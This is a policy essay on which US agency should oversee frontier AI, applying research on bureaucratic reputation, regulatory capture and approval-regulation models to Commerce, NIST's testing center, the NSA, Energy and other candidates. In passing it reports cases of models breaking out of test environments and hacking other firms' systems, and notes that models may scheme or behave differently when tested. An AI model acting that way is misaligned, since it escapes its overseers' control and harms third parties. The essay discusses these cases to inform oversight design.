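# Which agency should oversee frontier AI? The evidence from research on bureaucratic reputation

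## What has to be housed, and which agencies could house it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Overseeing it means testing those models and policing the companies that build them, and in the United States no single agency has that job. The Commerce Department runs a small testing center, while the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models call for special scrutiny. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the testing center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Congress has begun to consider more permanent arrangements. On December 4 Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each of which would set up a new regulator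 inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None is law, so it is still undecided which agency should oversee frontier AI. Research on bureaucratic reputation is relevant to that choice because scholars in the field argue that what an agency is known for shapes how strictly it works, whom it listens to and whether people accept its decisions.

### The jobs inside "oversight"

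The word covers at least six jobs, and each needs something different from the body that does it.

Measurement means finding out what a model can do, especially what harm it could do. The Commerce Department's testing center does this work. The center was called CAISI until it was renamed in 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Measurement requires scientists and early access to the models, but it doesn't require legal power as long as the companies cooperate.

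Standards define which test results are acceptable, and without them a result means little. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, wrote a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, would require frontier models to meet safety standards set by the government.

Somebody may also have to decide whether a model can be released. The clearest American example so far came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions eighteen days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A decision like this requires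 legal authority and officials willing to take the blame if they are wrong.

When something goes wrong anyway, an investigator must establish what happened. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would require frontier developers to report incidents. Jacobs had in mind recent cases in which companies' models broke out of test environments and hacked into other firms' systems. Investigators depend on companies to hand over embarrassing facts, and companies may hand over fewer to a body that can also fine them.

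Fining them is part of enforcement, and the same outline provides for civil penalties. At present a federal agency has little to enforce against a developer, since the federal testing scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, does direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that instruction doesn't cover the developers of the AI.

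The last job is looking after classified findings. If a test shows that a model can penetrate a certain kind of network, the result is useful to an attacker. The executive order therefore sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Whoever runs such a process needs secure rooms and staff with clearances, and has to accept that outsiders can't check the work.

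One body could do all six jobs, but nothing requires it, and there are reasons to keep some of them apart. Under the executive order, the NSA director both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. But splitting the work creates confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. A proposal to give oversight to Commerce or the NSA therefore needs to specify which jobs it covers.

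### Reputation, audience, identity and capture

Car crash tests are a familiar piece of government oversight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News described in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A parent choosing a car has no way to check any of this. She relies on a belief that the testers know what they are doing and would not shade a result to please a carmaker. Beliefs of that kind, about an agency's capacities, intentions, history and mission, make up its organizational reputation. (Scholars sort them into four dimensions, roughly results, morals, expertise and fair procedure.)

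The parent belongs to one of the agency's audiences, the groups whose judgment it depends on. Carmakers, Congress, the courts and the press are others. A test that reassures buyers may infuriate carmakers, and an agency with few supporters has to decide which group's anger it can tolerate.

Organizational identity is what an agency's staff believe its central purpose and way of working to be. Even under the same statute, engineers who think of themselves as researchers will tend to see a bad crash result as a finding to publish, while engineers who think of themselves as police will see it as grounds for an order.

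Regulatory capture would mean carmakers getting the tests changed to suit themselves at the expense of the people in the cars, for example through lobbying or the prospect of well-paid jobs for friendly officials. It counts as capture only if the industry's own efforts caused the change. If a president who dislikes regulation weakens the tests without industry pressure, drivers may be no safer, but that isn't capture and probably needs a different remedy. The distinction matters for AI because companies and the White House have both influenced how testing works.

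### The candidates

All three bills choose the Commerce Department, but the department and its Bureau of Industry and Security are really two separate candidates. The bureau licenses exports of sensitive technology and holds the department's coercive powers. The June letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the bureau inform a particular person that certain exports or transfers need a license. Neither was written for the release of AI models, and Bloomberg Law, in *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), called the use of export law unprecedented and legally doubtful. The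 bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, nonetheless expects more rules on frontier releases, S&P Global reported, while Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next company to comply. The bureau answers mainly to the exporters who need its licenses and to the officials whose security policy those licenses serve. The department as a whole has a broader clientele. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a guide from the Biden years, describes the department's work as advancing American economic growth and competitiveness.

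NIST is also in Commerce, but it is very different from the export bureau. It develops measurement methods and helps industry agree on standards, and it has no power to make an AI company do anything. CAISSI is part of NIST, and its tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations, serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The last is an unusual duty for a safety tester. NIST's main audience is the scientists and engineers, many of them in industry, who use its measurements. CAISSI's main audience is currently harder to identify. The center has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart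 gets. ABC News reported in November that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

Congress could settle the center's place by statute. In June a House panel advanced a bill to do that (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and the text from the House Science Committee puts the center inside NIST. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of another draft, describes establishing the center within the Department of Commerce. The difference may determine whether the testers' closest colleagues are metrologists or licensing officers, which is worth debating if organizational identity matters at all.

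The NSA has the largest role of any security agency today. It gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and under the executive order its director designates covered frontier models. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, but the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA's main audiences are the president, the military and the congressional intelligence committees, nearly all of whom see its work in secret.

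The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, does more of its work in the open. It can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, and it mostly has to persuade the hospitals, banks and utilities it tries to protect. Security officials also have a strong position at the center of government. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House task force on AI, according to a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

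The Energy Department comes up less often, but it has a lot to offer on measurement. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the nuclear stockpile, and the department's weapons laboratories have spent decades doing dangerous science in secret. The Future of Life Institute put that administration's budget at about $25 billion, some 2,500 times CAISSI's current budget. The department already helps CAISSI develop evaluations, but it has no authority over the release of AI models, and its main audience for weapons work is the military and the committees that fund it. One bill would have the department run a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The tests, some of them classified, would check for loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight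 into frontier AI*.

A new independent agency would sit outside every department, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do. It would have only the powers Congress gave it, and it would start with no reputation. Its first audience would probably be the legislators who created it and the judges who review its early decisions. Creating a new agency and making it independent are separate choices. The three current bills would create something new but put it under a cabinet secretary.

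The remaining candidate is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. In American finance, FINRA regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. No such organization has legal authority over frontier AI. If one did, its main audience would be its members, followed by the supervising agency, and the arrangement would depend heavily on how closely that agency supervised it.

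A more modest idea is to use private verifiers, which check individual companies without governing the industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes how the July version of the act would have had the government license outside organizations to check developers, and Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on them. The White House is already moving some way in this direction, with a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

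### Three tests for a home

How should one compare candidates as unlike as these? Three tests cover most of what people seem to want from an overseer.

A body is rigorous if it finds the dangers that are there and acts on what it finds. It can fail by allowing the release of a model that proves harmful (a release error) or by holding back one that would have done good (a delay error). A body that blocked every model would be strict but not rigorous, because it would make delay errors.

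Resistance to capture is an agency's ability to keep the companies it supervises from unduly influencing it. Capture is a greater concern than usual here because there are so few companies. A tester that works by voluntary agreement also depends on their goodwill for access to models, so a company that dislikes a finding can take longer to share its next model.

A body has public legitimacy when people accept its decisions as rightfully made, including people who wanted a different decision. The present American arrangement is weak on this point. The government finished its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. The tests could be excellent, but outsiders have no way of knowing,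 and the companies themselves may struggle to predict what a model needs to pass.

An agency can do well on one test and badly on another. The NSA, for example, might well be the most rigorous judge of a model's hacking ability but the least able to explain its rulings to the public. Which test should count most depends on the job, because secrecy does much less damage when an agency is measuring a model's abilities than when it is deciding to keep a product off the market.

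Very little research applies reputation theory directly to the question of which agency should oversee AI, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from agencies that review drugs, certify aircraft, test cars and license exports, and from surveys about government bodies in general. The analogies are imperfect, partly because a company can alter an AI model the week after a test, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. An AI regulator would also deal with only a handful of companies, far fewer than a drug regulator does, and each probably knows more about its own models than any official. A finding about drug reviewers is therefore some reason to expect the same of AI evaluators, but a weaker one if it depends on the product staying the same or on the regulator being able to risk its relationship with one firm.

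## Theory: how reputation gives an agency power and shapes its errors

The idea that reputation gives an agency power comes mainly from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard. He first developed it by studying the history of three American departments between the 1860s and the 1920s, and then by studying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug can go on sale. Many scholars have since taken it up. *Organizational Reputation in the Public Administration* (2021), a systematic review, covered 119 articles and seven books and listed the study of audiences among the areas that still need work. This gap matters because Carpenter's explanation relies mostly on audiences.

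### How good work turns into autonomy

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) calls the US Interior Department around 1900 perhaps the most politically feeble agency of its time, even though it controlled vast public lands, paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, and ran programs that benefited people in every state. In 1905 it lost the national forests to the Department of Agriculture, one of the smallest departments. Carpenter's explanation is that Agriculture had earned a reputation that Interior lacked.

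Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in Agriculture, started with real expertise and a lot of publicity about it. Much of the press came to believe that his bureau knew forestry better than anyone else in the country. Groups with little else in common then backed him, including women's clubs, the Audubon Society, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Joseph Cannon, the Republican Speaker of the House, had attacked the transfer of the forests on the House floor two years earlier, but by 1905 some members who had voted with him supported Pinchot. Once Pinchot controlled the forests, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the transfer act had not provided for. Cannon's allies were furious but could do very little about it.

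Carpenter calls this autonomy. An agency is autonomous when its officials act as they wish, and politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring something else. It need not be legally independent. Congress could still have cut Pinchot's budget or rewritten his powers, but it would have had to fight all of his supporters at once, on a subject where the public believed him. Harvey Wiley, the chief of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, had the same protection after Congress passed his food and drug law in 1906. More than a hundred organizations had backed the bill, and they defeated later attempts to restrict his bureau's work.

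The bureau's skill has to be unique for this to work, because a politician who can get the same service elsewhere has no need to defer. Its supporters also have to be varied, because an agency with one strong supporter tends to end up serving that supporter. Interior's pension office, for example, had a large following in the Grand Army of the Republic, the Union veterans' organization, and came to do what the veterans and congressional Republicans wanted. If an agency has a dozen supporters who disagree about most things, its officials can rely on some of them when others turn hostile.

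*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines a reputation as a set of beliefs "embedded in a network of multiple audiences," so one agency can have several reputations at once. For example, according to *Reputation FDA's Version*, Asterisk's review of Carpenter's later work, the public admired the FDA, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and most scientists accepted it.

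The people who build such reputations usually sit well below cabinet level. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) reports from Carpenter's book that innovations such as the parcel post came from bureau chiefs, who often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Such reputations take a long time to build. Wiley campaigned for twenty years before he got his law, so a bureau presumably needs chiefs who stay. CAISSI has no permanent director, so it is not yet in a position to build a reputation this way.

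### Four dimensions, and why an agency can't have them all

Rimkutė (2022), in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, describes the four dimensions of reputation in detail, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, another review of Carpenter's work on the FDA, summarizes each in a question or two. The performative dimension concerns results, meaning whether the agency got its decisions right and acted forcefully enough to make a difference. The technical dimension concerns the quality of the agency's staff and methods. The procedural dimension concerns whether the agency followed the rules that law and science prescribe. The moral dimension concerns whether it protects people, deals honestly with them and shows some compassion for those its decisions hurt.

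These kinds of reputation quickly conflict in practice. Suppose a government tester finds that an AI model already on sale can help an attacker break into hospital networks. Publishing the full method would let outside scientists check the work, which is good for the tester's technical reputation, but hospitals might reasonably feel that the tester had given attackers instructions. Giving the company a month to contest the finding is fair procedure, but it leaves the hospitals exposed for that month and makes the tester look slow.

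Limited time and staff cause part of the difficulty, but conflicting demands from an agency's audiences cause more of it. Carpenter and Ting point out in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* that, in drug regulation, patients' groups may favor quicker approvals while consumer safety groups favor slower ones. No speed will satisfy both, so an agency's officials have to choose which dimension to stress and which complaints to answer. Rimkutė quotes Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behavior: "look at the audience, and look at the threats."

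The studies that Rimkutė reviews suggest that agencies respond most vigorously when critics attack them where they are vulnerable, and try to protect whatever makes them distinctive. During the European dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, the head of the European Food Safety Authority publicly defended the integrity of its scientific process against what he called an orchestrated campaign. He later wrote that representing people's values was a job for politicians. His agency defended its technical standing and largely left the moral argument to others. Rimkutė concedes that researchers still know little about which dimensions agencies put first. An AI overseer will likely have to choose among the four dimensions, but how it will choose is much harder to predict.

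### Three kinds of power

A strong reputation lets an agency do more than its statute alone would allow. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how the FDA's power and reputation reinforce each other. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he divided that power into three kinds.

Directive power is the ability to give companies orders, such as to admit inspectors or meet manufacturing requirements. The Commerce Department used this power in its June order to Anthropic. Directive power depends less on reputation than the other kinds of power do, because a court can enforce a lawful order even if nobody respects the agency that issued it.

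Gatekeeping power comes from the ability to veto a product, and most of its effects are hidden from the public. A drug company may drop a promising compound during trials because it expects the FDA to refuse it. The FDA has then shaped what gets made without making a decision that a newspaper could cover. Carpenter observes that the FDA has fewer resources than most agencies, but that its veto gives it influence over drug research worldwide because the American market is so profitable. Reputation matters because the company has to guess what the FDA will decide. If it expected the agency to give way under pressure, the same legal veto would deter it much less.

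Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods that others use. FDA officials helped establish the practice of testing drugs in three phases, and researchers in other countries copied it. A body with no legal authority over AI companies might still acquire this kind of power. If CAISSI produced the best test for dangerous biological knowledge, developers and foreign governments might adopt the test and, with it, CAISSI's idea of what counts as dangerous.

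Carpenter and Ezell (2024), however, argue in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug regulator's influence over how companies run tests depends heavily on its power to keep products off the market. Companies follow the prescribed methods because they need the results to get approval. They also keep bringing new products to the same regulator and make most of their profit from the newest ones, so they have good reason to maintain good relations with it. Frontier AI companies also release new models regularly, so this part of the argument probably applies to them. But a tester without a veto has to persuade them by other means.

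Companies may also benefit from being regulated. Carpenter told *Pharmaceutical Executive* that he suspects the FDA's testing rules make the drug market more trustworthy as well as safer. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) uses a model to examine whether approval affects the confidence that consumers start out with. If it does, a company with a good product has some interest in a regulator that people believe.

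### When to stop testing

A reputation also affects the mistakes an agency makes. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats approval as a problem of deciding when to stop. A regulator receives a product whose danger, written μ, it doesn't know. Tests produce a running total of observed harm,

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where t is the time spent testing, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. A more dangerous product piles up harm faster, but luck can hide the difference for a while. The regulator keeps revising its estimate of μ, which is a weighted average of what it expected beforehand and what it has seen since. Its remaining uncertainty is

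S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

where s measures how widely danger varies among products in general. S(t) falls toward zero as testing goes on, and it falls fastest at the start, so early tests teach the regulator more than later ones do.

Waiting postpones the regulator's political payoff from approval, A, which is larger when many people want the product, when they are well organized and when they have nothing else to use. Approval also damages the regulator's reputation in proportion to the product's danger, and Carpenter assumes that the damage is permanent. A recall doesn't undo it, because observers conclude that the agency should never have approved the product. This assumption is plausible for AI even though a company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, because the officials who cleared the model would not regain their standing as quickly.

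Because approval is irreversible in this sense, the regulator should wait until the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a margin that covers the value of learning more. This margin shrinks as S(t) falls. After a very long review, the regulator would approve any product with μ below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future.

The model predicts that very quick approvals will be rare and that some products will never be approved, even though the regulator in the model has no power to reject anything outright. It also predicts that companies that submit often will get faster decisions, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. Up to a point, this advantage outweighs a bad safety record. So if the biggest AI companies cleared a government review faster than a start-up did, that would not by itself be evidence of capture.

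This example illustrates the logic with invented numbers and a simpler rule than Carpenter's. An AI model has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would do society 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. Each month of testing halves that chance but does 1 unit of harm through delay.

| Months of testing | Chance of defect left | Expected harm left | Harm avoided by the latest month | Expected harm plus delay |
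|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.00 | – | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 5.16 |

A regulator that weighs harm and delay as society does will test as long as the next month avoids more than 1 unit of harm, so it stops after two months. Suppose instead that the agency's reputation depends on people who will blame it fiercely for a disaster and hardly notice a delay. Its officials treat harm as twice its true size and delay as half. The fourth month then seems to them to avoid 0.63 units of harm for half a unit of delay, and the fifth only 0.31, so they test for four months. Another agency answers mainly to people who want the product. Its officials treat harm as half its true size and delay as double. Even the first month seems to them to avoid only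 1.25 units of harm for 2 units of delay, so they don't test at all.

The three agencies have the same scientists, tests and law. They differ only in the ratio of the two weights, and with these numbers each doubling of that ratio adds a month. Both skewed agencies do worse for society than the one that stops at two months. In this case the hasty agency does worse than the cautious one, with a total loss of 5 units against 4.31, but different numbers could reverse that order.

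People who study drug regulation often expect the weights to lean toward caution, because a release error is easier to see than a delay error. When patients die during a delay, their families have no way of knowing what would have saved them. When Carpenter and Ting tested their 2007 model on FDA decisions, they studied only bad approvals, partly because it would be almost impossible to know which drugs every regulator had wrongly rejected. Their examples show the same imbalance. When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, a clinical trial had already found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Critics blame the FDA for thousands of deaths from the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, but Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous study behind the figure.

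But delay can become visible if the people who suffer from it organize, as AIDS patients did in the 1980s. With frontier AI, developers suffer most directly from delay, and they know exactly how late their products are and can afford lobbyists. Depending on who the overseer's audiences are, the usual expectation that regulators will be too cautious may therefore be wrong for AI, at least until a serious accident.

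### When the company knows more than the regulator

In Carpenter's 2004 model, the regulator watches the test results come in. Carpenter and Ting add a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides when to apply. It can run a test, submit the product or give up. Tests cost money, and everyone sees the results. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can only accept or refuse a submission.

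These invented numbers fit the paper's set-up and illustrate the difficulty. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and the regulator wants at least 0.32. The company's private experience amounts to three successes in ten trials for a strong product and two in ten for a weak one. One further success, in a public test, brings the strong product to four in eleven, or 0.36, and the weak one to three in eleven, or 0.27. The regulator sees the same successful test in both cases. If half of all products are strong, those that succeed in the public test have an average quality of about 0.33, so the regulator approves them all, and two approvals in five are release errors. If only a third are strong, the average falls to 0.31. The regulator then has to turn some products away or make companies test again, which holds up some strong products.

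These errors come from what the regulator doesn't know, so better judgment can't remove them. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a regulator that knew what the company knew and could run its own experiments would make neither kind of error. That is a strong argument for giving whichever agency oversees AI its own testers and deep access to the models.

The model also predicts that when testing is short, bad products are more likely to get through if they come from companies that can test cheaply, which tend to be the largest. High testing costs tempt a company with a weak product to apply early and hope for approval, so the regulator is more suspicious of early applications from companies with high costs. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. Government access to frontier models before release currently lasts 30 days at most, so if the result carries over to AI at all, release errors are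 more likely among the larger developers.

The theory may not apply well to frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation rests on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet. Both models assume that the regulator sees every test, but AI developers have reasons to keep their testing private. Customers as well as developers can modify an AI model after approval and change its risks. An AI model may also behave well during testing and differently afterward. The observed harm in Carpenter's equations would then no longer reflect μ, and more testing would make the regulator more confident but not more accurate. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI, and they expect that better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could close some of the gaps.

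### Does reputation reward the right thing?

Officials can improve an agency's reputation by doing better work or by talking about their work more skillfully. The political scientist Moshe Maor has studied this kind of communication, including when regulators under attack speak up and when they keep silent. Work like his suggests that if audiences judge by what they can see, an agency concerned for its reputation may gain more from looking careful than from being careful. An AI tester could publish a long report on the harms that are easy to measure, skip the hard ones, and still be well regarded.

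Carpenter argues in his 2001 book that the reputations he studied rested on real capacity. Agencies with strong reputations had more talent, cohesion and efficiency than agencies with weak ones. That is believable for the Post Office, since anybody could see whether a parcel arrived. It is less reassuring for safety regulation, where success means that harm doesn't happen. Carpenter acknowledges in a 2004 paper that the FDA may not deserve its reputation for protecting consumers, because drug companies might have made their products safer anyway. Reputation probably reflects performance where audiences can check the results, which they can't do for AI oversight as long as the White House keeps its testing framework secret.

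The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Regulator Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the FDA had earned a reputation for scientific prestige, which is not the same as a reputation for weighing harms against benefits well. The agency in the illustration that tests for four months may do superb science and deserve its reputation, but it still tests for twice as long as it should. Carpenter doesn't really have a reply to this, and perhaps doesn't need one, since his theory is meant to explain what regulators do. But the objection matters to anyone using the theory to choose an AI overseer, because a respected agency can still be too strict or too lenient.

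Bertelli and Busuioc (2021), in *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, object on democratic grounds. Elected politicians normally control an agency by setting its incentives when they give it a task and by checking up on it afterward. Officials who build their own following can get around the incentives. Overseers then have to contend with the agency's authority, and the audiences who gave it that authority will resist them. Bertelli and Busuioc also suggest, in a passage that Rimkutė quotes, that a strong reputation can hide regulatory failures for a while.

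Carpenter describes how the Post Office, under the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock, became the most feared moral police the country had known. With support from prohibitionists, anti-vice societies and doctors opposed to abortion, Comstock repeatedly got Congress to extend his powers. But when President Theodore Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to use those powers against their political opponents after 1905, postal officials refused. The same independence that had made Comstock hard to stop also made the Post Office hard to misuse for political ends. That protection would have some value in an office that can hold up an AI company's main product, because any administration would be tempted to use such an office as a weapon.

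In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter answers the general charge that such power is illegitimate by arguing that in a democracy it is quite reasonable for a powerful agency to have a reputation for trust and expertise. He may be right, but his argument doesn't help a legislator correct an agency that is wrong but that everyone trusts. The best practical response is probably for Congress to write a duty to publish and a schedule of outside reviews into an AI overseer's founding statute, before the overseer has a following that could resist them. Adding them ten years later would be much harder.

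### An office inside someone else's agency

Carpenter didn't set out to write a theory of where to put a new office, but his account implies a good deal about it. An office that opens inside an existing department has no reputation of its own, so it begins with its parent's. The parent's audiences are the first to praise or threaten it, and the parent's leaders decide how much those threats matter. Its early choices should therefore lean the way the parent leans. In a department that exists to promote business, officials will hear about every week of delay. In a security agency they will hear about foreign hackers, and perhaps very little about a chatbot that harms its users. (What happens when a parent has a legal duty to promote the industry it polices is a further problem, with its own literature.)

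An office can overcome the disadvantage of sitting in a department with a different purpose. Pinchot and Wiley both built national reputations inside the Department of Agriculture, whose official clients were farmers. They had skills that nobody else in government could match, and they went directly to the press and to outside groups. Agriculture was also a fairly congenial parent, because it was the government's leading scientific agency as well as the farmers' representative. The parent's respect for the kind of work the office does seems to be what matters, even if the parent exists for some other purpose.

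Interior's Reclamation Service did worse. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave the department more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, but within about a decade the service had squandered its funds and Congress had put all of its projects under outside review. Money and legal authority didn't make up for its lack of reputation. This is only one case, though, and bad management might have ruined the service in any department.

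Formal independence doesn't guarantee an agency power either. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 as an independent regulator of railroads, and in 1913 told it to value the railroads' assets. Politicians expected the job to take a decade, but even crude estimates didn't appear until 1933. Each year from 1926 to 1928, the commission asked Congress to relieve it of another task, planning railroad mergers. Carpenter argues that commissions like this one mattered much less to the growth of American government than ordinary departments did. If he is right, a new independent AI agency would be free of a parent department's identity but would still have to earn its own reputation, as Pinchot did at the Forest Service.

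The account is weakest on the NSA. Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his study because the president has greater constitutional authority over foreign policy, which makes an agency's independence from politicians a different matter there. An AI testing office inside the NSA might become excellent at its work, but if few people outside the government could see that work, the office would struggle to gather the varied supporters who made Pinchot so hard to overrule. It would also depend on the president's support in a way that Pinchot did not.

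For the bills that would put an AI office in the Commerce Department, the theory suggests looking closely at who would control the office's hiring and publications. Carpenter found that general civil service reform was not enough to give agencies their own identities, and that agencies developed these one at a time, often by recruiting through their own professional networks. If the office's director can recruit AI scientists that way and publish findings without the secretary's consent, the office has a chance of winning its own audiences, though this will probably take years. If the secretary controls both hiring and publication, the theory predicts that the office will continue to weigh harm and delay much as the rest of the department does, regardless of the safety language in its statute.

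## Theory and reorganizations: capture and agencies with conflicting missions

If a new AI office is likely to take on the leanings of its parent department, it matters what those leanings are and where they come from. Some come from companies, which lobby officials, hire them and supply them with facts. This influence is the subject of research on regulatory capture. Other leanings come from the department's statute, because Congress often tells one agency both to help an industry grow and to keep it safe. The main finding of research on agencies with several missions is in some ways more worrying, because it implies that an agency can neglect safety even when no company has influenced it.

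### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, the classic statement of capture, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Government can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes or keep out new rivals. Keeping out rivals is often worth more than cash, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The public tolerates these policies because following and voting on each one would take ordinary people too much time and effort.

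Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where more farmers owned trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long enough that trucks posed little threat. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His account clearly implies that the largest AI developers might welcome a licensing system that start-ups can't afford.

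Many later scholars inferred capture whenever an industry benefited from a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this standard far too low, because almost any policy benefits somebody. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' views. The letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence of capture.

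Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for saying that an industry has captured a regulator. Whoever makes the claim must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. Policy must have moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. And the industry must have both intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the public benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $40 million, for a net benefit of $60 million. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents only $70 million of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $30 million a year, and the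 capture is weak. If the rule prevents only $30 million of harm, the public loses $10 million a year, and the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If so, finding some industry influence over an AI agency would usually be a reason to repair the agency rather than close it.

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture," in which companies get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. AI companies could plausibly try either. A large developer might support licensing in public while asking officials privately to make the tests easier.

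The requirement to show intent is hard to meet. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, reports the editors' admission that probably no case meets their standard without controversy. The nearest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines and, when Stigler wrote, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since 1938. The standard seems right for deciding whether to accuse an existing agency of capture. But a legislator designing a new agency has no record to examine, and can reasonably guard against kinds of influence that are merely plausible.

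### Money, jobs, information and outlook

Companies' money can influence a regulator even without bribery. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks until Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis, relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. It seems to have competed for these "customers" by promising lax regulation (Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). Companies can also give money to legislators, who put pressure on the agency.

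The prospect of a job in industry influences regulators more slowly. Kwak, a law professor, reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid making enemies, although a company might also want to hire the official who gave it the most trouble. AI developers can pay a good evaluator far more than the government can, so job prospects probably influence officials more in AI than in most industries.

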